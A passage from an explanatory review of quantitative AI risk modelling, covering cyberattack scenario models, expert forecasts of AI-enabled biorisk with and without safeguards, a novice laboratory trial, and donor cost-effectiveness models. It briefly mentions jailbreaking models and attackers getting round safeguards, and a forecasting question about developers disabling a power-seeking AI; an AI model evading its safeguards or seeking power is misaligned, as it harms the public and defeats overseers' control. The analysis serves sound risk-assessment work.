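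SaferAI's method can partly handle such progress, since a user can enter a higher score. But once AI systems solve every task on a benchmark, the model gives the same estimate for all of them, even if their abilities differ, and the experts have to start again with harder tasks. The models also do not cover AI agents that are themselves the attackers, because they count human attackers and each one's attempts. Experts raised this possibility with Murray and colleagues, who expected new kinds of attack to make up only a small part of the risk over the following 12 months.

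### Adding a safeguard

The models assume that attackers can use all of the AI system's abilities, whatever its developer does to prevent misuse. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for access, the probability that an attacker obtains the system's unrestricted abilities, but they left it out because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards of leading systems.

The access factor should multiply only the harm that AI adds, since criminals without AI would still attack. If H₀ is the harm without AI, H₁ the harm with unrestricted AI, and q the probability of access, then

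Expected yearly harm = H₀ + q × (H₁ − H₀).

In the invented ransomware example, a safeguard that stops half the attackers lowers the harm from $370 million to $235 million a year, a benefit of $135 million a year.

This probably overstates the benefit. The groups that get past a safeguard are likely to be the more skilled ones, who may cause more than half of the damage. Blocked attackers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If the best of these would raise the harm to 300 million dollars, blocking half of the attackers from the safeguarded system lowers the total from 370 million to 335 million. The benefit is then 35 million dollars instead of 135 million, and it shrinks further as open-weight models improve.

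The models would represent other defences by changing the factor each one affects. Better backups might lower the damage per successful attack, and arrests might lower the number of groups. Murray and colleagues present choosing between such measures as one of the main uses of their method, since the models show which steps AI makes easier. But neither paper calculates how much any safeguard or defence would reduce the harm, and neither includes costs. The team left out defenders' responses because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but a funder deciding how to help defenders would need to know what they would do without that help.

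### Risk thresholds and a network with defences

AI companies' safety policies mostly use capability thresholds, adding specified safeguards if a system can do a specified dangerous thing. Murray and colleagues object that such policies never measure the risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. Regulators have a similar reason to want risk models. California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul call for risk assessments, as the EU's Code of Practice does, but Jackson and colleagues note that they too largely leave the method open.

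With a numerical estimate, a regulator could set a limit on the risk itself, as the US Federal Aviation Administration already does for aircraft. It requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues describe a possible arrangement for AI in which developers must model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a limit before allowing a system onto the market.

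A limit of this kind also determines how good a safeguard has to be. Suppose a regulator accepts at most $150 million of added yearly harm from the ransomware scenario. Unrestricted AI adds $270 million, so q can be at most 150/270, or 0.56, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards stop at least 44 percent of attackers. But a real limit would apply to cyber risk as a whole, and SaferAI's nine scenarios don't add up to that total. The team had to define each scenario narrowly to estimate it, and Murray and colleagues admit that they gave up breadth to do so.

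Jackson and colleagues compare the scenario method with a proposal that uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds. SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks too, but simple ones, in which benchmark scores determine the factors and the factors multiply. They can calculate the overall chance of a successful attack, but they don't contain enough probabilities to answer other questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed if another has failed. A fuller network can include defences as separate variables, with arrows to everything they affect.

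This changes the value of safeguards because defences can overlap. Suppose defenders in the ransomware example may also start to use AI, which would hold yearly harm to 200 million dollars even if every attacker had unrestricted AI. A perfect safeguard is worth 270 million dollars a year if defenders don't adopt AI and 100 million if they do. If the two cases are equally likely, its expected value is 185 million. A model without a variable for defenders would give 270 million, about 46% more.

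But the network needs more inputs, because someone has to estimate the harm for each combination of safeguard and defence, and how likely defenders are to adopt AI. SaferAI needed nine experts and two rounds of questions to estimate ten factors in one scenario, and it didn't ask them about defences.

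## The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of biological risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute runs forecasting surveys and studies their accuracy. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), it asked experts to estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic, how that risk would change if large language models (LLMs) gained certain abilities, and how far safeguards would bring it back down.

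The 46 experts included faculty of leading molecular biology labs, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Fifty-nine percent of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. The institute also surveyed 22 superforecasters, whom it invited because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

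The outcome was a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, which is far short of an existential catastrophe. Participants gave a baseline forecast and then considered 13 scenarios about LLM capabilities. In one, LLMs match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Participants also assumed that AI had enabled 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and forecast the risk with and without two safeguards:

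- The most advanced AI models have to stay proprietary, so that outsiders can't download them, and their developers protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions).
- Major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar products to screen customers and orders.

| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| LLMs match the top virology team | 1.5% |
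| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters also expected LLM capabilities to raise the risk by a similar amount.

By these medians, the safeguards lower yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, which is 68 percent of the total risk and 89 percent of the increase over the baseline. If both yearly risks stayed constant, the safeguards would lower the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years from 11.8 to 3.9 percent.

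The 85 basis points apply only in a future where AI has enabled half of non-experts. A funder who thinks that future is 10 percent likely should count 8.5 basis points from it, plus whatever the safeguards would achieve in other futures. For example, order screening might stop someone who never uses AI.

The difference between the medians can also be far from the reduction in risk that a typical expert expects from the safeguards. Suppose one expert thinks the safeguards would lower the risk from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, a second from 1.25 to 1.2 percent, and a third from 5 to 0.3 percent. The median risk falls from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, as in the study, but the median reduction is only 0.1 percentage points.

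Forecasters disagree widely about the baseline. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, describe a later survey in which the institute asked 77 forecasters about almost the same outcome, but also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter gave 0.005 percent or less and a quarter gave 1 percent or more, a 200-fold range. With a spread like this, the mean can be much higher than the median. For example, forecasts of 0.005, 0.05, 0.3, 1 and 5 percent have a median of 0.3 percent and a mean of about 1.3 percent.

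### Asking for the effect directly

The institute's experts estimated the total risk with and without the safeguards, so an analyst can calculate the reduction in risk by subtracting one estimate from the other, without modeling any intermediate steps. Nobody asked Carlsmith's reviewers to forecast the risk both with and without an intervention.

Experts who forecast a total directly can allow for routes that a modeller would leave out, attackers who switch methods, and connections between steps. Their answer doesn't depend on how many steps a modeller chose to include. Direct forecasting is also less work for the expert, because it needs only one number for each combination of capability and safeguard. SaferAI's IDEA protocol required 50 best guesses per round for one kind of cyberattack.

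The disadvantage is that nobody can see how an expert got from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. The lower figure is for both safeguards together, and experts could agree on it while disagreeing about how much each one helps. If each safeguard independently stopped two-thirds of the added risk, a ninth of the 0.95 percentage points would remain, and the total would be about 0.4 percent. It would be the same if order screening stopped 89 percent of the added risk and the restrictions on AI models stopped none. A funder choosing between the two safeguards needs to know how much each one reduces the risk.

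Writing out the steps of a model can at least show where people disagree. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model, based on past cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events, to convert test results into estimates of risk. It estimates that if AI made another 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a study of attackers' other difficulties also found significant effects, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Reviewers' median estimates were similar. These figures are of the same order of magnitude as the institute's, which is mildly reassuring, although experts in a small field may share the same mistakes.

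The institute's experts also had to imagine how strict the safeguards would be. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, recommends universal screening with customer verification and mandatory reporting of customers who fail the checks. A weaker law might also count as screening but achieve less. The forecast assumes that governments adopt the safeguards, so an advocacy group estimating the value of its campaign would have to multiply the benefit by how much the campaign raises the chance of adoption.

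IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2026 survey by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. With cost-effective mitigations, five were still above 10 percent, including weapons and cyberattacks. These results look much worse than those of the biological study, in which safeguards cancel most of the increase in risk, but the two studies' wording differs. A catastrophe in the MIT survey could be 100 billion dollars of losses with no deaths, and "cost-effective mitigations" is vaguer than the biological study's two named safeguards.

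### Conditional forecasts and causes

A forecast of the risk if governments adopt a safeguard may not measure the effect of adopting it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains this with elections. Voters often turn against the governing party when the economy is bad, so an opposition victory can predict a bad economy even if the opposition would manage it well.

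Suppose that the two biological safeguards do nothing at all. Half of all futures have capable governments and a yearly risk of 0.8 percent, and the other half have a risk of 1.7 percent, so the average is 1.25 percent. If capable governments make up nine-tenths of those that adopt the safeguards, the risk given adoption is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.89 percent.

An analyst who subtracted one forecast from the other would conclude that useless safeguards reduce risk by 36 basis points. The subtraction could also understate the benefit of safeguards, since governments might adopt them only after a near miss shows that the danger is high. The experts may well have imagined adding safeguards to an otherwise unchanged world, which is the comparison a funder needs, but some could have interpreted the question differently.

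Researchers at the institute told the blog's author that one remedy is to specify many more conditions, so that little except the policy varies between the two forecasts. This soon produces too many combinations to ask people about, but AI forecasters could handle them. The institute is testing whether AI models can make causal forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and observe the true effect.

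### A laboratory trial with novices

The forecasts for the capability scenarios depend partly on whether an LLM that does well on written tests can help people in a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that nobody can say confidently whether AI raises biological risk without both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. It describes the research available at the time as at an early stage, often speculative and limited in its methods.

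*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better test. Hong and colleagues describe their study as the largest public randomised trial of how LLMs affect novices' performance in this kind of biology. Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and several mid-2025 LLMs, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Participants had eight weeks, all the necessary materials and very little instruction. The main outcome was the share who completed three core laboratory tasks. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict them.

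| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |

Most forecasters expected LLMs to help the novices, but the trial found no statistically significant effect. The virologists overestimated the novices' performance the most.

The two groups were about equal in size, so the results correspond to roughly five successes without LLMs and four with them. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of LLM access on the success rate runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6. This interval excludes an effect as large as the 15-point gap between the median forecasts, but it does not exclude a near doubling of the success rate.

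The result is most relevant to the scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus. In mid-2025, about one novice in twenty completed even the core tasks, and LLMs made no detectable difference. The scenario in which the safeguards would have reduced the risk by 85 basis points was therefore far from reality.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the risk in 2028. Newer models may help more, and a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks. Attackers might also have some training, and LLMs might help trained people more than novices. But an attacker would also have to obtain materials and avoid attention, which the participants didn't have to do.

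Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again after the trial, and 65 responded. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. The range of forecasts also narrowed, but respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the group.

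The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models had a different result. If 25 percent of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 5 percent of the other group, their median forecast of outbreak risk would be 0.7 percent. If half succeeded, it would be 1.3 percent. So a fivefold increase in novices' success raises the forecast risk only about twofold, presumably because laboratory skill is one of several obstacles. The forecasters expected LLM users to succeed 7 percent of the time in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in a 2030 one.

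### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Most of the institute's participants thought LLMs wouldn't match the top team on the virology test until after 2030. Working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

The same experts had said that LLMs reaching this level would raise the risk to 1.5 percent, so anyone who accepted their forecasts should have raised their baseline estimate from 0.3 percent towards that figure. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed their 77 forecasters, the median was still 0.3 percent.

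The two surveys had different participants, and some participants in the later one may not have known about the o3 result. Alternatively, people who imagine an LLM beating virologists may picture a world that is more dangerous in other ways, and then change their estimates less when the event happens without those other dangers. If so, the increase from 0.3 to 1.5 percent was too large, and the increase to 1.25 percent that the safeguards were supposed to cancel may have been too.

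The institute has a longer record from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The institute's later review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

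The two groups did differ on AI. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI advances that later happened, while subject experts had given them 24.6 percent. A fair score would also count the predicted advances that didn't happen, since otherwise someone who gave every advance 90 percent would score very well. Still, both groups were surprised by how fast AI improved, superforecasters more so.

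The tournament's best-known result is that the median expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Superforecasters also generally gave lower estimates than the experts for biological risks, but *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* warns that the experts weren't a representative sample, because the organisers had recruited some of them for their work on existential risk. The accuracy results don't settle which group is right about extinction. Superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI progress in the tournament but more accurate on the laboratory trial, where the experts overestimated how much AI would help.

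A funder who uses these forecasts therefore has to consider two opposite errors. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests and overestimated what passing them would mean in a laboratory. Astral Codex Ten gives another example of the first error, a forecast that AI had only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) in 2026. Some experts respond that advances in AI are closely correlated, so several such underestimates may amount to one large mistake instead of many.

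The institute partly avoids the problem by asking its current expert panel for the risk under stated speeds of progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from May and June 2026 of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table also includes the panel's forecasts without either assumption and those of AIRO, a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. Both sets of forecasts come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

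| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

A reader who thinks the panel underestimates AI progress can use the rapid row and ignore how likely the panel thinks that scenario is. But the difference between the slow and rapid rows doesn't measure the benefit of slowing AI down, because conditional forecasts don't estimate causal effects.

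AI forecasters could make conditional forecasts much cheaper, and the institute has begun to ask them about policies. The institute reports that one AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But in an earlier test by the institute, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and Astral Codex Ten reports that researchers expected this to improve only gradually.

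### Which questions would change people's minds

In an earlier project, the institute looked for the events that would be most informative about the risk from AI. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between 2022 and 2023. Each gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. They then named events that would substantially change this probability. A conditional tree is a small Bayesian network of such events, each branching on whether the one before it happened.

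The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen. A question scored highly if the forecaster expected its answer to change their estimate of extinction risk a lot on average.

Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction is 1 percent likely, and that an event with a 10 percent chance of happening would raise this to 5 percent. If the event doesn't happen, the probability must fall to 0.56 percent, because the two possibilities, weighted by their likelihood, have to average 1 percent. The average change is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.44, or 0.8 percentage points. An event that would raise the probability to 50 percent but has only a 0.1 percent chance of happening produces an average change of about 0.1 points, so it is less informative, though far more alarming.

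McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The table lists the top five from each set, with scores as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Questions from the interviews | Score | Popular questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | "Superalignment" succeeds | 0.28% |
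| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or freedom of movement | 3.55% | A long-running bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

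Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The exact ratio means little because it rests on quick judgments by eight forecasters about remote events, but the comparison suggests that popular questions about AI are a poor guide to its risk.

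Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. Experts, whose average probability of extinction was 17 percent, also valued questions about whether anyone had built an aligned system. The institute found a similar split in another study, in which worried experts and sceptics worked together to identify their main disagreements. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that many of the questions that would change one group's estimates would not change the other's, and that near-term economic effects would hardly change either group's.

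This kind of informativeness differs from the value of information in Barrett's asteroid example, which depends on whether an answer would change a decision. The highest-scoring question has a deadline of 2050, so its answer may come too late for a funder deciding now whether to support order screening. That funder would learn more from a test of how many dangerous orders the screening catches, even if the result barely changed anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

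## Rethink Priorities' cost-effectiveness model for donors

A donor who could pay for AI safety work could also give to malaria prevention or farm animal welfare. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works with charitable funders, published the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, an online tool for comparing such options. The tool estimates how much a project would change the risk of a catastrophe, multiplies this by the value of the future at stake, and divides by the cost. Its unit is disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000, where one DALY is the loss of a year of full health.

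Users can change the model's inputs. Rethink Priorities had planned to supply well-supported default values, but its staff couldn't agree on them. It now advises users to put very little trust in the defaults for individual projects, though the defaults are still useful for seeing how the model works.

### From a project to a change in risk

The default settings include an "AI misalignment megaproject" that costs between $8 billion and $28 billion. It has a 97.3 percent chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70 percent chance that it lowers the risk and a 30 percent chance that it backfires by raising it. A backfire raises the risk by 30 percent as much as a success would have lowered it.

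The calculation also depends on the size of the benefit. This example assumes that success would cut existential risk by 100 basis points, within the tool's range of 10 to 500 for one successful project.

| Outcome | Probability | Change in risk (basis points) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.973 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower risk | 0.027 × 0.7 = 0.0189 | −100 | −1.89 |
| Higher risk | 0.027 × 0.3 = 0.0081 | +30 | +0.24 |
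| Expected change | | | −1.65 |

At a cost of $18 billion, the middle of the range, this comes to about $11 billion per basis point. That figure falls to $2.2 billion if success would cut the risk by 500 basis points, and rises to $109 billion if it would cut the risk by only 10.

The chance of backfire reduces the benefit here by about an eighth. If a backfire were as large as a success, the reduction would be 43 percent.

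The tool's wording leaves it unclear whether a successful project's cut in risk is absolute or proportional. It describes such a project as one that "reduces absolute existential risk by a factor" within the range, but Rethink Priorities also writes that it measures effectiveness as a proportional cut in yearly risk. An absolute cut of 1 percentage point removes 100 basis points of risk. If total risk is 5 percent, a proportional cut of 1 percent removes only 5, which lowers the expected cut from 1.65 basis points to 0.08.

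Some readers thought a project this expensive should have a much better chance of success than 3 percent. Rethink Priorities replied that the money makes a difference only if alignment is too hard to solve without it but can be solved with it. Even then, someone has to persuade developers to adopt the solution. That is a reasonable argument for a low number, but not for 2.7 percent in particular. The defaults also gave the megaproject a higher chance of failure than a small AI project. A reader said that a larger project should be more likely to have some effect, good or bad, and a member of the team agreed.

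### From risk to years of healthy life

The model assumes that a project changes the risk for a few decades at most. If extinction has a yearly probability of 0.2 percent and a project lowers this by a hundredth of its value, the project removes about 1 basis point of risk over five years and about 4 over twenty. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about Rethink Priorities' research, Clatterbuck (2024) calls persistence, meaning how long the effect lasts, an extremely strong driver of a project's value. Her example is a law that Congress overturns after five years, which is worth much less than one that lowers the risk for a century.

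By default, the model counts the value of the next 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. If 10 billion people lived through all of those years, the future would contain 10 trillion years of life, and each basis point would be worth 1 billion of them. The megaproject's 1.65 basis points would then avert about 92 DALYs per $1,000. The actual model also allows for later extinction and for disasters that kill many people without ending humanity. One user's run of the defaults gave these results:

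| Option | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Simulations with no effect | Range under different attitudes to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken welfare campaigns | 719 | 19% | 221 to 717 |
| AI misalignment megaproject | 154 | over 99.6% | −56 to 154 |
| Portfolio of biological risk projects | 132 | over 99.9% | 0 to 132 |
| Nanotechnology safety megaproject | 73 | over 99.9% | −10 to 73 |
| Charity that just meets the standard of the evaluator GiveWell | 21 | 0% | 16 to 21 |
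| Cash transfers to poor households | 1.7 | 0% | 1 to 2 |

The AI project almost never has an effect because the model simulates whether events happen, as well as their probabilities. A project that lowers the chance of extinction helps only in the rare runs where extinction would otherwise have happened. With the numbers in the worked example, the megaproject would prevent extinction in about 28 of the tool's 150,000 runs and cause it in about four.

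Averages based on so few runs are unreliable, especially if the model allows a future of more than 1,000 years. The value of preventing extinction then varies enormously from run to run, and one extreme result can determine the sign of the average. Rethink Priorities found that the average swings between positive and negative and stabilizes only after billions of runs. This instability comes from the sampling method and is not evidence that the expected value is zero. A reader suggested calculating the chance of preventing extinction directly and simulating only the value of the future, which would avoid most of the difficulty.

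Correlations between inputs are harder to fix. Like the MTAIR calculator, the model draws its inputs independently. Suppose a project lowers the risk by 4.3 basis points in futures where humanity stays on Earth and raises it by 1 basis point in futures where humanity settles the galaxy. If the two futures are equally likely, the project lowers the risk by 1.65 basis points on average. But nearly all the value is in the futures where humanity settles the galaxy, so the project does great harm in expectation. Rethink Priorities gives a similar warning, though it doesn't claim to know of any such correlation.

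The model also leaves out catastrophes that are as bad as extinction but that people survive, so it assigns no value to preventing a permanent AI dictatorship.

### Duffy's twelve scenarios

Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities compared AI safety and similar work with other causes for donors who ignore the distant future. She counted only the next 120 to 180 years, which roughly covers the lifetimes of people now alive, their grandchildren and perhaps their great-great-grandchildren. She assumed a population and quality of life close to today's.

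Duffy imagined twelve ways that a $100 million project on existential risk could turn out. None is specific to AI. They differ in how likely the project is to have an effect, how likely that effect is to be good, and how large a success or a backfire would be. The table lists them from most to least cost-effective and keeps Duffy's numbering. The last column applies to a donor who is slightly averse to making no difference or doing harm.

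| Scenario | Chance of an effect | Chance that an effect is good | Expected cut per $1 billion (basis points) | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Value to a slightly risk-averse donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 567 | 67,125 | Positive |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 72 | 8,525 | Positive |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 55 | 6,320 | Negative |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 | Positive |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 6.9 | 806 | Negative |
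| 8 | 90% | 55% | 3.5 | 422 | Negative |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 3.2 | 374 | Positive |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1.5 | 200 | Negative |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 | Positive |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.8 | 88 | Negative |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 0.3 | 47 | Negative |
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 | Negative |

Duffy considers the top three implausible. According to Clatterbuck, researchers in the field typically think an effective project removes between 0.1 and 10 basis points per $1 billion.

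Duffy estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, averts 19 DALYs per $1,000. The nine plausible scenarios therefore range from slightly worse than bed nets to about 44 times as good. A project has to remove about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as good as bed nets.

The comparison with animal charities depends on how much a hen's welfare counts. With values close to Rethink Priorities' own estimates, campaigns to free hens from cages avert the equivalent of 1,132 human DALYs per $1,000, more than any of the nine plausible scenarios. With much lower values, the campaigns avert 73, less than seven of the nine.

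These results weaken the claim that, even for people who care only about the next few generations, work on existential risk is far better than everything else. They don't show how good any real project is. Duffy chose the probabilities herself, and the lowest chance she gives a project of having any effect, good or bad, is 20 percent. That is more than seven times the default for the AI megaproject, although her projects cost far less.

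### Donors who dislike risk

A donor who maximises expected value would be almost indifferent between scenario 7 and scenario 9, which have nearly the same average. A risk-averse donor might fund the first and refuse the second, because scenario 9 will probably do nothing and could well do harm. Rethink Priorities studied three kinds of risk aversion:

- Avoiding the worst: the donor gives extra weight to the worst states of the world, such as extinction.
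- Making a difference: the donor dislikes spending money that achieves nothing or does harm.
- Ambiguity aversion: the donor dislikes gambles whose probabilities are unknown.

One of the formal methods is risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. The result is ordinary expected value if r(p) = p, but unlikely improvements count for much less if r(p) = p².

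In the megaproject example, the worst outcome is 30 basis points of added risk. The project does better than that with a probability of 0.9919, and it removes 100 basis points with a probability of 0.0189. With r(p) = p², its value is

−30 + 0.9919² × 30 + 0.0189² × 100 = −0.45.

A change in the donor's attitude alone turns the project's expected cut of 1.65 basis points into the equivalent of an increase of 0.45 basis points.

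The last column of Duffy's table reflects a stricter version, in which a project counts as making a difference only if it actually prevents or causes a catastrophe. Under the milder version, which counts changes in probability, scenarios 3, 5 and 8 keep a positive value. The scenarios with both a low chance of any effect and a high chance of backfire still lose value, and most turn negative as the aversion increases.

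Donors who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes tend to favour work on existential risk. If humanity has a 95 percent chance of survival and a donor weights probabilities by r(p) = p², raising that chance by one basis point counts for almost twice as much as it would to a risk-neutral donor. Duffy found that this raised the value of her scenarios relative to other causes but didn't change her main conclusions about hens and bed nets. Clatterbuck adds that extinction may not be the worst outcome, since humanity could survive for a very long time in a terrible state.

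It isn't obvious that donors should care about making a difference themselves. A flood wall protects a city even if no flood ever comes, and a donor who refuses to fund it because it might never be needed leaves other people at risk. While working on the project, Clatterbuck became less sympathetic to donors' aversion to the risk of making no difference. She became more sympathetic to ambiguity aversion, because many of the high estimates relied on precise probabilities for which she had no evidence.

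She also applied these ideas to AI, but warned that this part was speculative. Governance work and evaluations of AI systems look fairly safe. A pause could backfire if it let malicious developers get ahead, and trying to design new abilities for AI agents looks worst to a risk-averse donor.

### How much future there is to protect

Rethink Priorities found that the value of reducing existential risk over the long run depends mainly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it expands into space. Its researcher Arvo Muñoz Morán compared assumptions about risk and growth. In one scenario, risk and yearly value stay constant. In another, risk falls sharply after the present period and value grows with the cube of time. Clatterbuck reports that the future is worth 110 million times as much in the second scenario as in the first. By comparison, researchers' estimates of the risk removed per $1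 billion differ by a factor of about 100.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, argues that across a range of assumptions, believing that humanity faces a high risk of extinction greatly reduces the value of lowering that risk, rather than increasing it as one might expect.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century has the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

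v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r.

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, the value rises by f × v, whatever r is. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth v, the value of one century. According to a summary of Thorstad's paper, humanity probably won't last long anyway when risk is high, and there is little risk to remove when it is low.

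Thorstad's argument is much stronger against claims of astronomical value than against funding AI safety at all, because one century of human life is still worth a great deal. If 10 billion people are alive throughout the century, v is 1 trillion years of life. With a risk of 20 percent per century, removing one basis point of risk is worth 500 million years of life. A project that removes 1.5 basis points per $1 billion would then avert 750 DALYs per $1,000, about 39 times as many as bed nets in Duffy's estimate.

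The usual reply is that risk may be high only for a limited period, often called the time of perils. If this century's risk is 20 percent but the risk in every later century is 0.01 percent, surviving this century gives humanity an expected 10,000 centuries. Reducing this century's risk by one basis point is then worth v, 2,000 times its value if the risk stays at 20 percent forever.

Reducing risk by one basis point is highly valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Its value falls by about 90 percent if ten more centuries with a 20 percent risk each come first, and by 99 percent if the later risk is 1 percent per century instead of 0.01 percent.

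People who doubt the reply may still reach a high estimate. Suppose a donor thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall to 0.01 percent after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20 percent. That 1 percent chance provides about 95 percent of the expected value of a basis point. One commenter on Rethink Priorities' post argued that surviving the dangerous period could be worth the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy lives. Another answered that, with a population like today's, this would require a long-term risk of about 10⁻⁶⁰ per century, and that people tend to imagine enormous futures without making their probabilities correspondingly small. With a much larger population, the risk would not need to be that low, but the objection to assigning such probabilities by intuition still seems right.

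An aligned superintelligence might bring about the safer period by protecting humanity from later dangers. Rethink Priorities suggests that users who expect this could enter a very low level of risk for the years after the next century and treat a project as slightly raising the chance of reaching that period. But the model doesn't directly represent projects that permanently change humanity's path.

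Alexandrie and Eden raise a different problem in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* They show that in standard population models, other interventions can also have lasting benefits large enough to make them at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk.

Suppose that births and deaths are always proportional to the number of people alive. Saving 0.01 percent of today's population, about 820,000 people, then makes every later generation 0.01 percent larger. That is worth about as much as adding one basis point to humanity's chance of survival, if survival is otherwise likely. At an invented cost of $5,000 per life, saving that many people would cost $4.1 billion. This is cheaper than the $11 billion per basis point in the megaproject example, but about six times the cost per basis point in a scenario where $1 billion removes 1.5 basis points of risk.

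This equivalence depends on the extra people having extra descendants indefinitely. If the population soon reaches a fixed limit, the long-term effect disappears. Still, the 2023 model counts up to 1,000 years of benefits from preventing extinction but no long-term effects of health charities. When a reader pointed this out, Rethink Priorities acknowledged that the model leaves out some effects of other causes, but thought that adding them would make the results depend too much on which effects it chose to include.

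### Setting a price for a basis point

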